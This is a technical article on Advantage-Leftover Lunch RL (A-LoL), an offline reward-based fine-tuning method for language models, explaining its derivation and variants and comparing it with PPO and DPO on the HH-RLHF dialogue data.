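# Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL): offline policy-gradient training of language models

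## Training on existing responses, with each response as one action

Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL, or A-LoL, is a method for fine-tuning a language model with rewards, using only existing responses. *Improving Language Models with Advantage-based Offline Policy Gradients* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, May 2023) first described it. The six authors worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The final version, *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2024), appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

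Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes new responses throughout training and a scoring model grades them. Baheti and colleagues asked whether a model could learn from rewards in much the same way using only a fixed set of existing text, such as old chat transcripts, Reddit replies or another model's output. Because some of that text is bad, their method discards the responses that score below expectation, and the "leftover lunch" in its name refers to those that remain.

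### Policies, rewards and advantages

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying those probabilities along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives probabilities to actions, and a language model is one.

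Ordinary supervised fine-tuning adjusts $\theta$ to make a given set of responses more probable by minimising their negative log-likelihood, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so it is also called *NLL training*. It weights every response in the data equally, including careless and offensive ones.

A *reward* is a number that a scorer gives to a whole response. The scorer can be a hand-written rule, a classifier, or a *reward model*, which is a network trained on human comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a network to score the higher-ranked response in each pair above the other. Such scores are useful but noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted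 the choices of labelers whose rankings they weren't trained on about 70% of the time.

The *policy gradient* connects rewards to weights. If $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the model earns on a prompt, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Moving the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes response $y$ more likely, and NLL training on $y$ moves them in the same direction. So a policy-gradient step amounts to NLL training on the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward.

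Raw rewards make poor weights because prompts differ in difficulty. A reward of 0.6 is bad on a prompt where the model usually gets 0.8 and good on one where it usually gets 0.3. The *value estimate* is the reward predicted for a prompt before any response is seen, and the *advantage* is the reward minus the value estimate, which is −0.2 in the first case and +0.3 in the second. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes gradient estimates less noisy. In A-LoL, the value estimate predicts the reward for responses from the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. Training changes a second copy, the *target model*, $\pi_\theta$.

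The formula averages over responses from the current model, so the average is skewed when the responses come from somewhere else. The standard correction is an *importance weight*, the probability of the response under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that produced it. A-LoL uses the reference model in the denominator, regardless of where the response came from. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its per-token ratios, so small changes compound. If each of 40 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about seven times more likely.

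### What PPO and DPO take in

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method in early RLHF, needs a set of prompts and a reward model. In each round, the target model writes responses and the reward model scores them. A second network, the critic, predicts the eventual reward from each partial response, so that each token gets its own advantage. PPO then takes a few gradient steps, limiting the effect of importance weights far from 1, and penalises the target model for drifting from the reference model. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) counts up to four models in memory at once: the target model, the reference model, the critic and the reward model.

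PPO is an *online* method, meaning the model generates new responses for every training batch. Generation is slow because the model produces tokens one after another. The A-LoL team's PPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model took about six days, almost six times as long as the offline methods. The problem has since grown with reasoning models. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these models can use 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens on an answer, and that one slow answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. Engineers now often run generation and training on separate machines and accept that the responses come from a slightly outdated model.

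*Offline* training uses a fixed set of responses. A developer can score them all once, in advance, and training then takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model generates no new responses to learn from. It can only move toward responses already in the data, and the data contain none of the mistakes it starts making partway through training.

The best-known offline method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced in the same month as A-LoL. DPO takes in pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). Let $h(y)$ be the log-ratio for a response $y$, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the target model and its probability under the reference model. DPO minimises

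$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the target model to the reference model. This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to human comparisons, except that the log-ratio of the two language models stands in for the reward. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the current model ranks the pair the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

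DPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, though, and plenty of text has no such pairing. A Reddit reply has a vote count, and a chatbot's answer about a Wikipedia article may have a score for factual faithfulness but no rejected alternative. A single preference label also cannot easily express several separate goals. A-LoL is meant to address these limitations by working offline, as DPO does, and learning from numerical rewards, as PPO does.

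### The whole response as one action

Reinforcement learning describes a task as an episode, a series of steps in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, may receive a reward, and moves to the next state. Most PPO code for language models treats each token as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, so a 50-token response is a 50-step episode. A-LoL instead treats the prompt as the only state and the entire response as one action, after which the episode ends. Researchers call a one-step task like this a *bandit* problem.

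OpenAI had already described InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit in 2022, though it still ran PPO there with a per-token penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues trace the description to work from 2017 and explain why it suits text. The result of appending a token is fully predictable, nobody intervenes between tokens, and the reward model gives no score until the response is complete. The intermediate states therefore contain no new information from outside the model.

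This approach has three practical benefits. The most important is that the reward can come from any scorer that can grade a finished response. The scorer doesn't have to grade partial responses or be differentiable.

The reward can also be the sum of several scores. In the A-LoL experiments, the reward for a chatbot trained on Reddit replies was the sum of five scores, each between 0 and 1. They came from a fluency classifier, a safety classifier that reads the reply in context, an engagement classifier, a model that predicts upvotes, and a formula that rewards unusual vocabulary. A weakness of a plain sum is that a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Weighting the scores equally is also a judgement about what matters.

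Finally, A-LoL needs only one value estimate per prompt. PPO's critic has to predict the final reward from every partial response, and it has to be updated as the model changes during training. A-LoL estimates value for a model that never changes, so a developer can compute every value and advantage in the dataset before training begins. On the dialogue data in the main experiment, fitting the estimator took about ten minutes and 280 sampled responses.

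Researchers disagree about whether A-LoL should be called a policy-gradient method. Baheti and colleagues present it as a class of offline policy-gradient algorithms. Lambert groups it with DPO among methods that define an objective over whole responses but "are not policy-gradient estimators". There is a good case for Lambert's stricter usage, because the policy-gradient formula holds for responses drawn from the model itself, or from another model whose probabilities are known, and A-LoL's data often come from neither.

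### No credit within a response

The main drawback of treating a response as a single action is that its good and bad parts get the same credit. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the response's advantage applies equally to every token. If a helpful answer contains one foolish sentence but still scores above expectation, training makes that sentence more likely too.

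This may affect A-LoL more than online methods that make the same assumption. When a model trains on both its above-average and below-average responses, stock phrases appear in both, so the positive and negative updates to them partly cancel. A-LoL discards the below-average responses, so no negative updates offset the positive ones. In this respect it behaves like NLL training on better-selected data.

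The A-LoL paper notes that the single-action assumption may not hold in multi-turn dialogue where each utterance has its own reward. Its main dataset consists of conversations, but the set-up avoids this problem by treating the whole conversation history as the prompt and only the last reply as the action. The paper also suggests combining A-LoL with rewards for parts of a response as future work.

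### Later evidence on whole-response actions

In February 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues made the general case for treating a whole response as one action in RLHF. They wrote that nobody had explored the idea for aligning language models, although A-LoL had used it offline nine months earlier. Their experiments were online and compared REINFORCE, which applies the plain policy gradient above to the whole response, with PPO and a "vanilla" policy gradient that treats each token as an action. They measured how often each model's output beat a reference response, with GPT-4 as the judge, on Reddit post summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH).

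| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The first two rows come closest to a clean test of the assumption, and they differ by at most three points. This supports the modest conclusion that treating a whole response as one action loses nothing on tasks like these. The much larger gap to PPO is harder to interpret. On the Llama dialogues, the PPO model's replies averaged under 17 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE, which suggests that the PPO run had a separate problem. Another experiment gives clearer evidence that per-token value estimates did more harm than good on short replies. It varied how much weight PPO gives to the critic's predictions about partial responses,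 relative to the reward received at the end, and the final reward fell steadily as that weight increased.

Assigning credit to whole responses has since become common. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, has the model write several responses to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the value estimate, which removes the need for a critic. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus that average, and many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or to the preamble. GRPO and A-LoL therefore assign credit in the same way but get their responses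 and value estimates from different sources.

GRPO and one variant of A-LoL use a separate importance weight for each token, so the size of the update varies within a response. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents, points out that this variation does not assign credit for what each action contributed to the outcome.

How much this matters depends mostly on length. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, judges that one advantage per response works reasonably well for single answers of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. It becomes uninformative for agents that take dozens of turns, where a wrong tool call at turn three receives the same penalty as all the sound work after it. Finer credit seems to help even in GRPO's ordinary uses. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*,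 keep each response's average advantage but redistribute it among the tokens according to the reward model's gradients. Their method beat GRPO in all four settings they tried.

Mishra and colleagues also analyze rewards that arrive turn by turn, a case the A-LoL paper sets aside. GRPO compares the total reward of a conversation with the value of its opening prompt, so the current turn gets credit for rewards from earlier turns, and the error grows as the conversation goes on. In online training this error mostly adds noise, because it does not depend on what the model does at the current turn. It could do more damage in training on a fixed dataset that keeps only above-average examples. If a developer scored each whole conversation as a single action, a bad late reply could stay in the training set because the conversation began well.

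## The training objective and its variants

With the whole response as one action, the target model's expected reward is a sum over every response it could write:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y} R(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

To turn the gradient of this sum into an average over existing responses, Baheti and colleagues multiply and divide each term by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the result is

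$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\, R(x,y)\; r\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This step is exact, provided the reference model gives nonzero probability to every response the target model could write. The next step is an approximation that replaces responses sampled from the reference model with those in the training data, on the grounds that the reference model learned to imitate them. The resulting update, R-LoL, is the reward times the importance weight times the gradient of the log-probability.

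The denominator of the importance weight should strictly be the probability that whoever wrote the data would produce the response. That probability is unknown, so A-LoL uses the reference model's probability instead, and the reference model never imitates the data perfectly. At the first training step, the target and reference models are identical, so every importance weight is 1, however unlikely the reference model was to produce the response.

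An experiment in the May 2023 version of the paper suggests that the mismatch matters. The team trained GPT-2 on 10,000 positive film reviews and measured how positive its continuations were. Starting from a reference model already fine-tuned on positive reviews, R-LoL scored 73.2, compared with 70.8 for reward-weighted training without the importance weight. R-LoL scored 61.6, below the simpler method's 62.2, when both started from a model fine-tuned on positive and negative reviews, which imitated the data less well.

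A-LoL replaces the reward with the advantage, $A = R(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the reference model's value estimate. In the exact formula, subtracting $V(x)$ leaves the average gradient unchanged because the extra term is $V(x)$ times the gradient of $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, a sum that is always 1. This is no longer guaranteed when outside data replace the reference model's samples or when the algorithm discards examples with negative advantages. With these changes, A-LoL is better thought of as a rule for selecting and weighting examples, motivated by a policy-gradient derivation. Because the value estimate is frozen, it also becomes outdated as the target model improves. A response that narrowly beat the reference model may be worse than what the target model writes halfway through training, but A-LoL still makes it more likely.

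### From value layer to update

Algorithm 1, the paper's pseudocode, begins by training a value layer, a small attention network with a single-layer output network on top of the frozen reference model. The layer takes the reference model's final internal representation of a prompt and outputs one number. The reference model writes one response to each validation prompt, the reward function scores it, and the layer is trained to predict that score by minimising squared error. The score of a single response is a noisy estimate of the model's average reward on a prompt, so the layer has to smooth over similar prompts. Using validation prompts is sensible because the reference model was trained on answers to the training prompts and would probably do unusually well on them.

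The value layer then estimates the value of every training prompt, and the algorithm discards examples whose advantage is zero or negative. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, scoring the 143,000 training examples took about four hours, and A-LoL discarded about 46,000 of them. This shortened training from 9,000 steps to 6,093, so the whole procedure finished sooner than plain NLL training, which took about a day.

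The training loop draws examples by priority sampling. The probability of drawing an example is its advantage divided by the sum of all the advantages. For each example drawn, the algorithm computes the importance weight, clips it to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and moves the weights along

$$A \cdot \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

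It repeats this until the reward on validation prompts stops improving.

Suppose the value estimate for a prompt is 0.45 and the data contain three responses with rewards of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30. Their advantages are 0.30, 0.05 and −0.15, so the algorithm discards the third. It draws the 0.75 response six times as often as the 0.50 response. It also multiplies each update by the advantage, which is another factor of six, so over many draws the 0.75 response counts 36 times as much.

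A policy gradient would give a ratio of 6 to 1. Sampling uniformly and multiplying by the advantage produces this ratio, and so does sampling in proportion to the advantage without multiplying. Algorithm 1, taken literally, samples in proportion to the advantage and also multiplies by it, which weights each example by the square of its advantage. The paper doesn't comment on this. The squared weighting concentrates training on the few responses that score far above expectation, which helps if those scores are right and hurts if they are reward model errors.

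An ablation on HH-RLHF compared priority sampling with uniform sampling from the whole dataset, once with negative advantages left in and once with them set to zero. Priority sampling reached the highest validation reward, but the comparison doesn't show whether squaring the advantage helped. With negative advantages set to zero, about a third of the uniform draws contribute nothing, so priority sampling may have done better only because it wasted fewer draws. A run that sampled by advantage without also multiplying by it would have separated the two explanations.

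### Why whole-response weights saturate

The importance weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so small changes per token can move it far from 1. If each of 40 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the weight is $1.1^{40} \approx 45$. The A-LoL experiments used $\epsilon = 0.9$, which limits weights to between 0.1 and 1.9, so a weight of 45 is clipped to 1.9. A 40-token response reaches the upper limit when its tokens are on average 1.6% more likely than under the reference model, and the lower limit when they are about 6% less likely.

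Baheti and colleagues found that 66% of whole-response importance weights were above 1.9 and 23% were below 0.1, so only about one response in nine had a weight within the clipping range. The other weights are clipped to either 1.9 or 0.1, a 19-fold difference. When the researchers computed a separate weight for each token, 19% of the weights were above the range and 5% were below it.

The switch also favours responses that have already become more likely, which need the least reinforcement. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes the problem for individual tokens in online training. Among examples with positive advantages, tokens that have become more likely get the largest weights, which makes them more likely still, while tokens that have become less likely get small weights and stay less likely. The same weighting is reasonable for examples with negative advantages,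 but A-LoL doesn't train on any. A good response that became less likely early on, perhaps as a side effect of updates on other examples, gets a nineteenth of the importance weight of one that became more likely.

The importance weight needs some clipping. In an ablation, the run without clipping soon produced undefined loss values and the model degenerated completely. Training with $\epsilon = 0.9$ worked slightly better than with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Because $\epsilon = 0.2$ keeps every weight between 0.8 and 1.2, where it has little effect, the small difference suggests that the importance weight contributes little to A-LoL's results on this dataset.

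### Three ways to replace the weight

The paper tests three variants that change only the importance weight. The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ in each method, ignoring priority sampling. $R$ is the reward and $A$ is the advantage.

| Method | Factor | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| NLL training | 1 | all |
| Weighted behaviour cloning | $R$ | all |
| R-LoL | $R$ × clipped weight of the response | all |
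| A-LoL | $A$ × clipped weight of the response | $A > 0$ |
| A-LoL reference-free | $A$ | $A > 0$ |
| A-LoL sequence | $A$ × clipped weight of each token | $A > 0$ |
| A-LoL KL | $A - \beta$ | $A > 0$ |

A-LoL reference-free sets the importance weight to 1, so its training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the selected responses, weighted by advantage. Computing the advantages still requires the reference model.

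A-LoL sequence, despite its name, works token by token. The exact update multiplies the gradient for every token by the same product of ratios. This variant multiplies the gradient for each token by that token's ratio alone:

$$A \sum_{t} \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

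The first version of the paper used only per-token weights and presented them as an exact consequence of the chain rule for probabilities. Baheti and colleagues later correctly called them an approximation, since the weight for token 30 ignores how the probabilities of the 29 tokens before it have changed. But about three-quarters of the token weights stay inside the clipping range and can vary, and the team credits this for the more diverse output of A-LoL sequence.

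A-LoL KL removes the importance weight and adds a penalty meant to keep the target model close to the reference model. KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The final version of the paper gives the update as

$$A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

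where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (An intermediate version has the ratio of the two log-probabilities in place of the log of the ratio, almost certainly a slip.) Because the reference model is frozen, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant and its gradient is zero. The update therefore reduces to

$$(A - \beta)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The penalty subtracts a fixed number from every advantage, however far the target model has moved from the reference model. A working KL penalty would multiply the gradient by the current log-ratio, which would start at zero and grow as a response became more likely than it was under the reference model.

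The fixed subtraction could make training penalize good responses. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the advantages of 0.30 and 0.05 in the earlier example would become 0.20 and −0.05, and training would lower the probability of the second response even though it was better than expected. Such downward updates would tend to dominate late in training, because they keep their full strength as a token's probability approaches 0, while upward updates shrink as the probability approaches 1.

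This may explain A-LoL KL's uneven results. Its reward on HH-RLHF dropped late in training. It degenerated on a commonsense task, completing short statements about causes and effects, which the team attributed to "over-optimization of KL penalty". The reference model for that task already averaged about 0.85 on a reward that cannot exceed 1, so most advantages must have been below about 0.15, and even a small $\beta$ would have made many of the factors negative. The variant trained without trouble on a dialogue task whose reward was the sum of four scores, which leaves room for larger advantages. This explanation assumes the team's code follows the printed formula and $\beta$ was similar across tasks.

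### Relation to earlier methods

R-LoL reduces to NLL training when the reward and the importance weight are both set to 1. If only the importance weight is fixed at 1, restricting rewards to 0 or 1 gives data filtering, and allowing any reward value gives *weighted behaviour cloning*, which is NLL training with each example weighted by its reward. All importance weights equal 1 at the start of training, so R-LoL's first step is identical to a step of weighted behaviour cloning. The two methods differ only once the target model has changed.

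Baheti and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) for their weighted behaviour cloning baseline, but that method resembles A-LoL more closely than the baseline does. According to a review published by NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, the method weighted each action by an estimate of its advantage, using either binary or graded weights. A-LoL reference-free applies much the same idea to whole responses, with a value estimate that takes far less compute to train.

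GOLD, which Pang and He published in 2021, starts from a similar offline policy gradient but treats each token as an action. It assumes that the reference model's probabilities are constant, so the importance weight becomes the target model's probability for the token, and more probable tokens count for more. Because GOLD uses the reference model's log-probabilities as rewards, the A-LoL experiments compare A-LoL with a modified version, Reward GOLD, that can use a task's own reward.

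The paper describes A-LoL as "a form of one-step PPO" on a fixed set of responses. Both methods multiply an advantage by a clipped ratio of new to old probabilities, but PPO keeps replacing the old model. In the paper's PPO run, the target model wrote 16 responses, trained on them four times, and then wrote new ones, so the ratios had little time to drift from 1. A-LoL compares the target model with the same reference model for about 6,000 steps, which helps explain why so many of its ratios saturate.

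Clipping also affects the gradient differently in PPO and A-LoL. PPO maximises the smaller of $rA$ and $\text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A$. When the advantage is positive and $r$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, the smaller term is constant, so its gradient is zero and the example stops affecting the model until $r$ falls back below $1+\epsilon$. In A-LoL's update as printed, the clipped weight only multiplies the gradient. For a response with an advantage of 0.30 and a weight of 3, with $\epsilon = 0.9$, PPO makes no update, while A-LoL multiplies the log-probability gradient by 0.30 × 1.9 = 0.57. The May 2023 version of the paper supports this reading because it describes the importance weight as outside the gradient.

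*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) identifies two purposes of PPO's clip, which are to discourage updates that would take the model far from the old one and to keep extreme ratios from adding noise. A-LoL's clip, as printed, only limits the noise. Every update still makes its response more likely, at up to 1.9 times the strength it would have without the importance weight, although Baheti and colleagues write that the clip discourages big changes from the reference model. PPO's rule would also suit A-LoL poorly, because 66% of whole-response weights are above the ceiling and those examples would contribute nothing.

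### Later work on the same choices

Two methods for online training, both from 2025, revisited these decisions at much larger scale. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced GRPO's token weights with a single weight per response and reported more stable and efficient training. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)*, a page in the documentation for the SWIFT training library, explains that each token weight rests on a single sample, so it can't correct the distribution and mostly adds noise. It also argues that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does.

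GSPO is not clear evidence for standard A-LoL over A-LoL sequence, because it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their raw product. If 40 tokens are each 10% more likely, GSPO gives a weight of 1.1, while A-LoL gives about 45. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) explains that the averaging is meant to curb the exponential growth of the raw ratio. Averaging also allows a much tighter clip. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists GSPO's settings as 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. The weight may not matter much, however. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), a 30-billion-parameter model learned mathematics about equally well with and without GSPO's importance weight, as long as the clipping rule still decided which responses to train on.

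The other method, CISPO, came from the Chinese company MiniMax and changes how clipping works. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) found that PPO-style clipping was removing the gradient from rare but useful words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. Their probabilities start low and rise sharply after one update, which pushes their ratios over the limit. CISPO caps the token's weight but keeps its gradient, which introduces a slight bias. On a mathematics benchmark, it matched DAPO, a GRPO variant with a looser upper clip, in half the training steps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still used CISPO.

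As printed, A-LoL sequence also caps a token's weight while keeping its gradient, so CISPO's results give that part of the design some support. The support is indirect because CISPO trains on newly generated responses with both positive and negative advantages, and its old model is always a recent version of the model being trained. Lambert describes another method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, that clips whole-response weights for responses with negative rewards and uses no importance weight for those with positive rewards. A-LoL reference-free also uses no importance weight for the examples it keeps, which all have positive advantages.

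## Comparison with DPO and PPO on the HH-RLHF data

Each example in HH-RLHF is a conversation with an AI assistant that ends in two alternative replies, both written by a language model. A human labeled the better reply. People asked for help or advice in three of the dataset's four subsets and tried to draw out harmful replies in the fourth, the red-teaming subset. Baheti and colleagues removed about 20,000 training examples whose replies broke off at a colon, which left 143,000 conversations for training, 280 for validation and 8,207 for testing.

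All 12 methods in the experiment started from the same reference model, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on HH-RLHF with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model and training only a small set of added weights. The team ran each method with three random seeds. A 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model supplied the rewards during training, and a larger OpenAssistant reward model scored the test replies.

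DPO trained on both replies in each pair. The A-LoL variants used only the preferred replies and dropped those with negative advantages, which left about two-thirds of them for training. PPO used only the prompts and generated 16 replies in each of 6,000 rounds. Counting repeated passes over each batch, it processed about 2.7 times as many examples as a full offline run.

### Reward, length and diversity

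The table gives averages over the three seeds, with the spread after the ± sign. Length is in words. The last column is the number of different three-word sequences in a model's replies divided by the total number, so repetitive text scores low.

| Method | Reward | Length | Distinct trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies in the test data | 50.3 | 46.7 | 0.773 |
| Reference model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 0.404 |
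| NLL training | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 | 0.552 |
| R-LoL | 55.1 ± 0.6 | 38.6 | 0.640 |
| A-LoL reference-free | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 40.7 | 0.651 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 | 0.657 |
| A-LoL sequence | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.727 |
| A-LoL KL | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44.0 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 | 0.503 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 | 0.546 |

DPO had the highest average reward, as Baheti and colleagues state on their conference poster. Its lead over A-LoL KL was 0.7 points, smaller than DPO's own spread across seeds, so it is fair to call the two comparable. All four A-LoL variants clearly beat NLL training, and most of that gain doesn't depend on the importance weight. Weighted behaviour cloning, which uses rewards but no advantages, scored 54.8. Switching to advantages and dropping examples with negative advantages raised the score to 56.4, and the importance weight added about one more point.

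The methods rank differently across the subsets, which the average doesn't show. On the red-teaming conversations, the three A-LoL variants that use an importance weight or KL penalty scored between 64.3 and 65.7, and DPO scored 60.9. DPO beat the best A-LoL variant by 4.3 and 2.3 points on two of the three helpfulness subsets, and scored slightly below A-LoL sequence on the third. PPO scored 64.0 on red-teaming but stayed close to the reference model on helpfulness, and fell below it on one subset. In the paper's sample conversations, PPO often replied that it was sorry and didn't understand. Such replies are safe but useless, which may explain its scores.

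DPO's replies were about 60% longer than A-LoL's, and some repeated themselves. When asked how to take revenge on an ex-girlfriend, the DPO model repeated that it was a system designed to help people until it reached the length limit. The trigram measure somewhat exaggerates the difference, though, because longer replies contain more repeated phrases even when the writing is equally varied. DPO still scored higher on it than the reference model did. Short replies can also be a disadvantage. When a user asked for details about the Turkish War of Independence, DPO described the war, while PPO and all the A-LoL variants shown gave no useful information.

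DPO was also less consistent. Its average response length varied by 5.9 words across seeds, compared with 1.9 for A-LoL, and its validation reward varied more during training. The difference is noticeable with three seeds, but that is too few to measure it precisely.

These rewards are only a rough guide to quality. The NLL-trained model, which learned only to imitate the preferred replies, scored higher than the replies themselves. Either imitation removed some of their faults, or the reward model gives higher scores for something in the imitations that people might not value.

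### GPT-4 and human judgements

The team therefore asked GPT-4 and human annotators to compare replies from the best models with the preferred replies in the test data. The judges picked the safer reply for red-teaming prompts and the more helpful one for the rest, and could also answer "tie" or "neither". The team showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and kept only consistent verdicts. In the human evaluation, three annotators judged each pair, and the team kept only pairs with a majority verdict. The table shows how often each model won, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

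| Judge and question | DPO | A-LoL | A-LoL sequence | A-LoL KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, safety | 60.2% (83) | 68.4% (76) | 73.2% (82) | 66.2% (80) |
| GPT-4, helpfulness | 41.2% (260) | 53.8% (249) | 54.7% (247) | 45.4% (249) |
| Humans, safety | 53.5% (43) | 46.7% (45) | 63.3% (49) | 53.5% (43) |
| Humans, helpfulness | 47.8% (138) | 53.5% (127) | 49.3% (134) | 48.9% (137) |

Only one of the four gaps between A-LoL sequence and DPO is clearly larger than chance would produce. That is the GPT-4 helpfulness gap, which is 13.5 points with a 95% margin of error of about 9. The GPT-4 safety gap is 13 points with a margin of 14. In the human judgements, the safety gap is 10 points with a margin of 20, and the helpfulness gap is 1.5 points with a margin of 12. These margins treat the samples as independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might narrow them a little, but reliably detecting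 a true ten-point difference would take about 400 comparisons per model.

According to the paper's abstract, humans rated the A-LoL models safer and more helpful than the baselines. On wins alone, plain A-LoL did worse than DPO on safety, with 21 wins out of 45 against 23 out of 43. In its discussion, the paper counts ties together with wins, which favours A-LoL. By that count, plain A-LoL leads DPO on human-judged helpfulness by 68.5% to 55.0%, slightly more than the margin of error. But with three variants, two questions and two ways of counting, one lead of that size could easily be due to chance.

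For helpfulness, DPO had the better rewards on two subsets but the lowest win rate in GPT-4's evaluation. The instructions to GPT-4 probably contributed to this discrepancy, because they said that a good response should not contain unimportant, repetitive or irrelevant details. That standard is reasonable, but such details were DPO's main weakness in this experiment.

### How fair the baselines were

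Several choices probably held DPO back, including the learning rate. All the offline methods used 0.0002, and the paper reports no separate search for DPO. The team tried four learning rates for PPO, and the best was 0.00002, a tenth as large. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) later trained DPO on the same dataset at 0.000001 in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Methods like QLoRA usually need higher rates than full fine-tuning, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, too high a rate would help explain DPO's instability and repetition.

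Decoding may have hurt DPO as well. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition, and could write at most 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words. Many of DPO's replies must have reached that limit, since they averaged 67 words and several of the printed examples stop mid-sentence. Testing with a longer limit and some random sampling would have shown how much of the problem came from DPO itself.

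A-LoL also trained on scores from a reward model, whereas DPO used only the preference labels. That reward model was closely related to the one used for evaluation, which gave A-LoL an advantage, but DPO still matched it. Baheti and colleagues list A-LoL as needing no human preference data, which is true of the algorithm and of their other tasks. On HH-RLHF, however, preference labels determined which reply in each pair A-LoL trained on, and the reward model was trained on human preferences.

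The PPO baseline looks even weaker. Its validation reward barely rose after the first 2,000 of 6,000 rounds, and its replies became very short. Baheti and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a good starting model and a well-calibrated reward model. They also tested an outside 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, which scored only 37.1. That model had a different base model, so its score is weak evidence about PPO itself.

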